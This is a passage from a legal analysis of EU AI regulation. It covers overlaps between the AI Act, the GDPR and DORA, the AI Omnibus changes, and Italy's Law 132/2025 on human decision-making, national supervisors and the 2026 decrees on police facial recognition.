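The TikTok case shows another drawback of centralisation. In 2022 Raffiotta approved of the Garante's urgent order and, with Baroni, criticised the one-stop shop that put Ireland's authority in the lead. In 2025 he preferred a stronger lead authority and a smaller role for the others, so that the rules would be applied uniformly. That would give Ireland's authority more influence over a similar case and the Garante less. Uniformity makes it clearer who is responsible, but people lose protection if the responsible authority acts slowly.

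### Different laws for different interests

The main reply to Raffiotta is that these laws overlap because they protect different interests. In the bank example, the GDPR protects applicants' control over their data, DORA protects the financial system from IT failures, and consumer credit law protects borrowers from debts they can't repay. The AI Act deals with the program's reliability and its effects on rights. A secure and accurate program may still use data the bank had no right to collect. If Simoncini is right that the Act is mainly market legislation, the case for keeping a separate data protection law and authority is even stronger.

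The EU legislature makes a similar argument about product safety. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, it states that the AI Act's high-risk requirements address dangers specific to AI and therefore complement product law "without duplicating" it, but it also admits that the Act and the machinery rules might overlap.

The laws can impose different duties because they protect different interests, but that doesn't justify making a bank describe the same program twice. Raffiotta doesn't dispute that the laws aim to protect people, though in the chapter in Fargnoli's volume he asks whether the threat comes from large companies or from the misuse of technology. The bank poses both dangers, since it holds power over applicants and could misuse the program. His best proposal is therefore a modest one from the 2025 article, which calls for a single assessment and a single notification covering data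 protection, AI and cybersecurity. This would eliminate repeated work while letting every authority keep its power to act.

### Standards written by private bodies

Another democratic problem would remain even if one authority enforced everything, because two private associations write the technical detail of many high-risk duties. The AI Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the rest to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that follows a standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Companies may choose another method, but they must then prove that it meets those requirements.

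Technical standards can involve political choices. Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" training data, so a standard may have to specify which groups developers compare and how large a difference in error rates is acceptable. Those choices could determine how much inequality a compliant credit-scoring program may contain. The program's developer assesses its own compliance, and no outside body checks it before sale. Voters have no direct influence over the experts who draft the standard, and large companies can afford to send more experts than civil rights groups can.

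Pistorio (2024), in *La co-regolazione nell’ecosistema digitale tra etero-regolazione e auto-regolazione*, argues that public and private bodies must share some rule-making because public regulation alone is inadequate and private self-regulation has spread without control. Pistorio also asks whether public technical standards can make this arrangement compatible with constitutional principles. The AI Act offers some safeguards. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. It is easier to defend letting private bodies draft methods for measuring accuracy than letting them decide how much inequality the law should tolerate.

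Raffiotta complains mainly that the standards arrive late, so companies face duties before they know how to meet them. In response, the European Union's Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. This should reduce duplication, but it also lets private bodies write more of the rules.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

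According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI Omnibus is part of a wider Digital Omnibus Package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Raffiotta considered his proposals consistent with the Commission's plans for simplification. The adopted text does some of what he proposed.

| Raffiotta's concern | Position after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|
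| Duplicate impact assessments | Deployers can reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment; both duties remain |
| Duplicate incident reports | No single report covers the AI Act, the GDPR and DORA |
| Overlap with product law | AI in machinery moves mainly to the machinery rules; by August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws protect people equally well |
| Too many authorities | The AI Office has sole power over more systems; national authorities keep the rest |
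| Duties before standards | High-risk duties start later |
| Computing threshold for general-purpose models | No change |
| AI literacy as a legal duty | A weaker duty on companies; more support from public bodies |

The changes help manufacturers most. A maker of industrial robots will deal mainly with one set of rules, although the Commission must add AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. Makers of medical devices, whose double burden Raffiotta criticises, must wait for the Commission to decide which duties it can limit.

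The bank gains less, because credit scoring is a listed use and not a regulated product, so the new power to limit duplicate product requirements doesn't apply. The bank can still copy parts of one assessment into the other. The AI Office won't replace the Bank of Italy either, because the European Union left companies that use another company's AI system under national supervision. But the authorities must cooperate more closely. The Garante can go through the Bank of Italy to obtain documents that the bank keeps under the AI Act, and it can still question the bank directly.

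The Omnibus contradicts Raffiotta's advice on two points. He wanted the Commission to make more use of implementing acts, which are binding rules on how to apply a law uniformly, but the legislature removed or narrowed several of the Commission's powers to adopt them. He also insisted that AI literacy was a legal obligation and not an ethical extra, but the Omnibus softened that obligation.

AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists new deadlines and a clearer division of supervisors' powers among the main changes, and confirms that the risk-based approach remains. The package simplifies the rules within the existing system. The preamble urges authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations, but a preamble isn't binding, as Raffiotta points out about another part of the Act. The Omnibus therefore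 only partly addresses his complaint about repeated work and barely addresses his complaint about divided responsibility.

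## Human decision-making and the room left to national law

The AI Act leaves several matters to the member states, including the choice of supervisors. Italy used that freedom in Law 132/2025. The law also goes further than the Act on human oversight, the requirement that people can understand, supervise and override an AI system. Whether Italy was allowed to go further depends on how much of the subject the Act already covers.

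### Matters for the member states

The Act does not cover national security, military or defence uses of AI. States aren't implementing EU law in these fields, so the EU Charter gives people little protection. Italy's Law 132 also exempts much of this field, including the work of the intelligence services and armed forces, and some police work, when it is done for national security or defence. Article 6 of that law still requires this work to respect the rights in the Italian Constitution, so the Constitution is people's main protection.

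Each state also appoints its own authorities and sets penalties within the Act's limits. For a banned use, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so an Italian ministry that breaks the Act can be fined only if Italian law allows it.

States may be stricter than the EU on biometric identification. The Act prohibits the police from identifying people in real time in public places by their faces or other physical traits, but allows exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. The police can rely on an exception only if national law permits it, so a state that passes no such law keeps the full ban.

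States may also protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI. Article 11 of Law 132 requires employers that use AI to tell workers about it in cases that Italian labour law already defines.

### Selling AI and using it

Outside these areas, states have much less freedom. When an EU regulation fully harmonises a subject, states can't add duties of their own, because a company that meets the EU rules must be able to sell throughout the single market. The Act is meant to prevent Italy, for example, from making every chatbot pass an Italian ethics test, which would leave a French company able to sell its chatbot in France but not in Italy.

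It is less clear whether states may regulate how people use AI. Davide Baldini, in *I confini del diritto dell'Unione nella regolazione dell'IA* (2025), argues that the Act harmonises the sale of all AI systems, even harmless ones, but harmonises their use only through the disclosure duties in Article 50, such as those on deepfakes. States may otherwise restrict use, provided they respect the free movement of goods and services.

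That condition is hard to meet. In a 2009 case on an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers, the Court of Justice held that banning the use of a product can obstruct trade, since few people buy what they can't use. The Court accepted the ban on road safety grounds. Italy would need a similar justification to limit the use of AI, and would have to show that no milder measure would work.

Baldini's distinction has an awkward result for systems that the Act barely regulates. He gives the example of software that sets online prices and may charge more to people who urgently need a product. The Act imposes no specific duties on such software, but because the software counts as an AI system, Italy can't impose its own requirements on the company that sells it. Italy could only try to restrict how shops use it.

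Baldini applies the same reasoning to Article 13 of Law 132, which allows lawyers, accountants and other professionals to use AI only to support their work, in which their own intellectual effort must prevail. He considers this compatible with the Act, subject to the free-movement test. He has more doubts about professionals' duty to tell clients which AI systems they use. Article 50 of the Act lets states add disclosure duties for users of the systems it covers, but the Italian duty applies to every AI system, and Baldini doubts that protecting fundamental rights requires it.

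His argument relies partly on a prediction that the Court of Justice will read the Act as market legislation because of its legal basis. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, finds the degree of harmonisation harder to classify, since the Act lets states act in several areas. But she also thinks the Act covers every use of AI except in fields it expressly excludes, which would leave Italy less room to legislate than Baldini allows.

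If the Court of Justice held that the Act barred an Italian safeguard, the safeguard could survive only under the counter-limits, which protect supreme principles and inviolable rights. A judge would first have to refer the case to the Constitutional Court. Baldini cites Gallone, who raises the possibility of invoking the counter-limits in public administration, where the Act's high-risk list omits many uses that seriously affect people. An open clash between the courts is unlikely. In the Taricco case, on time limits for prosecuting tax fraud, the Constitutional Court first asked the Court of Justice to reconsider, and in 2017 the Court of Justice conceded enough to avoid a conflict.

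### Two Italian courts on algorithms

Raffiotta briefly discusses human decisions in public administration in a footnote to his chapter in Fargnoli's volume. He writes that administrative courts have differed on how to reconcile competing needs. In judgment 4409 of 2021, the administrative court for Lazio held that the human element in public decision-making is indispensable. He contrasts this with judgment 8472 of 2019, in which the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that even a decision fully determined by law is an exercise of public authority. He doesn't say which approach he prefers.

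The Council of State saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions, because offices exercise the same public authority whether or not they have discretion. It was replying to the view of some lawyers that algorithms should be allowed only where the law dictates the result, such as a pension calculated from years of service. Its position made it more open to automation than the Lazio court.

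But the Council set conditions. People must be able to learn that an office used an algorithm and how it works, the algorithm must not discriminate, and a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. In the case before the Council, the education ministry had assigned teachers to posts by algorithm. The Council ruled against the ministry because nobody could understand how the program had made the assignments.

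Both courts require a human being to be involved, so they are closer than the footnote suggests, but they may still differ on what that person must do. Suppose a ministry must rank 10,000 grant applicants. Under the Council's approach, officials can start from the program's ranking if they can examine and correct it. Under a strict reading of the Lazio court's position, an official would have to assess the applications herself, and the ministry would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

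### Oversight in the AI Act and in Law 132/2025

The AI Act is closer to the Council of State's position. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article requires a person to make each decision.

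The GDPR comes closer to that by giving people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises.

Law 132 focuses on who makes the decision rather than on how the system is designed. Under its own Article 14, public offices may use AI only to support decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them. Article 15 reserves to judges every decision on the interpretation of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the outcome of a case. Article 7 leaves medical decisions to doctors.

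| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law 132/2025, Articles 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk systems | All AI systems |
| Who has the duties | Providers and deployers, public or private | Public offices and judges |
| What a person must do | Monitor the system and be able to override it | Take the decision; in public offices, also answer for it |
| Start | December 2027 for listed uses | 10 October 2025 |

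The Italian rule protects more people than the Act. If a town council used AI to handle requests for residents' parking permits, the system would probably not be high-risk, so the Act would require no human oversight, but Law 132 would still require an official to decide. The rule has no risk tiers, so it resembles the open principles that dealt with Raffiotta's own examples of TikTok and police cameras.

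It is weaker on what makes human judgement effective. An official who receives 300 recommendations a day may approve them all without reading them, and she would still be solely responsible for the decisions. Law 132 requires public offices to train staff and adopt suitable safeguards, but within their existing budgets. The Act's design duties would require a system she could question, but they start more than two years after the Italian rule. Until then, she may be held responsible for decisions made with a program that its maker has no duty under the Act to make understandable to her.

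Neither law covers every algorithm, because Law 132 adopts the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The program that assigned the teachers may have been of this kind. The Council of State's conditions, along with the GDPR, remain the main safeguard for such programs.

Article 3 of Law 132 complicates Article 14 by providing that the law creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. Read literally, this would remove most of the effect of the rule on parking permits. A better reading is that Article 3 concerns requirements for the technology, while Article 14 regulates how officials use public power. That reading also fits Baldini's distinction between sale and use. He might still object to another part of Article 14, which requires offices to let people know how their AI works,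 because he sees a similar risk in a French law on algorithms in the public sector.

### How Italy made the law

The law came partly from the AI strategy committee on which Raffiotta sat. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary whom the committee assisted, has said that much of its work went into the bill. The committee had thirteen members, so this doesn't show that Raffiotta wrote any particular clause.

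The cabinet approved the bill on 23 April 2024. On 2 August, the Garante adopted a formal opinion on it, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024). Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, who had edited *AI Anthology* with Raffiotta, took part as the Garante's vice-president.

Italy also had to notify the European Commission of its draft law, because EU law requires states to submit draft technical rules that could obstruct the single market. The Commission replied on 4 November 2024 with a detailed opinion, which is a formal objection. According to Agrati (2025), the Commission warned that Italy could face infringement proceedings if the final law ignored its points.

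The Commission challenged two articles of the bill. Article 23 would have required a notice at the beginning and end of any content that AI had created or altered, even in part. It would also have required video platforms to give users a way to flag such content. The AI Act already regulates the labelling of artificial content, and Burelli argues that even an identical national rule would be unlawful, because it would obscure that the duty comes directly from EU law. The adopted law has no such labelling rule.

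The other challenged provision, in Article 5, directed public purchasing platforms to favour AI suppliers that kept critical data in Italian data centres. This could have disadvantaged a supplier with servers in France. Parliament softened the provision, so that buyers "may" favour such suppliers for strategic data, but must respect competition law and the principle of non-discrimination. Some members had proposed extending the preference to data centres anywhere in the EU, which would have answered the objection more fully. According to the Senate's print of the bill, the Chamber of Deputies also deleted a stricter clause that would have required most AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy.

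Burelli also objected that the original bill limited AI in the courts to organising work and legal research, whereas the Act treats AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk but lawful. The final Article 15 drops that general limit. It reserves decisions to judges, and the Act's preamble also says that the final decision must remain human. The Italian provision is therefore much easier to reconcile with EU law than the one she criticised.

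Parliament also made a useful correction to the first draft, which mentioned only a general duty to respect EU law. According to the commentary *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, a parliamentary amendment added the present requirement to interpret the law in conformity with the AI Act. The Chamber passed the bill on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions. The opposition Democratic Party voted against it, and Deputati PD's *DDL sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025) objects that the bill lacks funds and gives weak protection to workers and sensitive data. The Senate gave its final approval in September.

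Burelli thought the bill would be superfluous even if it didn't conflict with EU law, and that its purpose was mainly political. This criticism is fair for provisions that repeat the Act, but less so for the bill's Article 14, which gives people who deal with public offices a safeguard that the Act reserves for high-risk systems.

### Italy's AI authorities

Article 20 of Law 132 designates two existing agencies, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). AgID promotes AI and oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. ACN supervises the systems themselves and can carry out inspections and impose penalties. The Bank of Italy, Consob and the insurance supervisor IVASS are responsible for AI in finance, and the Garante keeps its powers over personal data.

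The Garante had wanted a larger role. In March 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, told Parliament and the government that it had the expertise and independence needed to apply the Act. Parliament elects the Garante's members, whereas AgID and ACN answer to the prime minister's office. The Act requires all supervisors to act independently and impartially. For high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice, it also requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. A government agency will find it hard to meet those conditions, particularly when it supervises the government's own police.

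Italy chose existing agencies, which avoided the extra independent authority that Raffiotta had feared but made supervision less independent. This choice fits his later call for stronger governments better than it fits the Act's requirements for supervising police and courts. AgID must also promote AI while overseeing the bodies that certify it, and these tasks may conflict.

### The 2026 decrees

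Law 132 leaves much of the detail to the government. Parliament gave it twelve months from the law's entry into force, until 10 October 2026, to adopt decrees adapting Italian law to the AI Act. The government must first obtain opinions from parliamentary committees, the Garante and the Conferenza unificata, the body in which the state meets regions and local authorities (Conferenza unificata, 2026).

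The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two drafts on 10 June 2026. According to Ferrari (2026), one covers the authorities' powers, penalties, testing schemes, training and some aspects of work, and the other covers police use of AI and civil and criminal liability. Federica Meta (2026), in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*, reports that AgID and ACN remain central to the system. In its press release, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), the cabinet calls training the condition that makes the national AI strategy possible. Raffiotta also considers training a priority.

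The government sent the governance draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), to the Senate on 3 July. The Garante adopted its opinion, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), on 14 July. These consultations are the latest confirmed steps for the decree.

The police decree caused more controversy. In June the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said that AI would support the police but never replace human decisions, according to Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026). In late July a Commission spokesperson called facial recognition in public places a prohibited practice. This simplified the Act, which allows national exceptions, but it increased the pressure on an already divided governing coalition.

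In the decree's latest confirmed step, the cabinet approved an amended text on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026) reports that the basic rules on facial recognition stayed the same, but that both a prosecutor and a judge must now review its use. The new text also rules out a permanent biometric archive and strengthens the Garante's role. The judge is the most important addition. The Act requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to authorise access to phone data.

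Once in force, the decree could supply the legal basis that the Garante found missing in the SARI Real-Time case, but the police would still have to show that each use was necessary and proportionate. Human checks will also depend partly on Italian law. The Act normally requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but it lets national law waive this for the police where a second check would be disproportionate.
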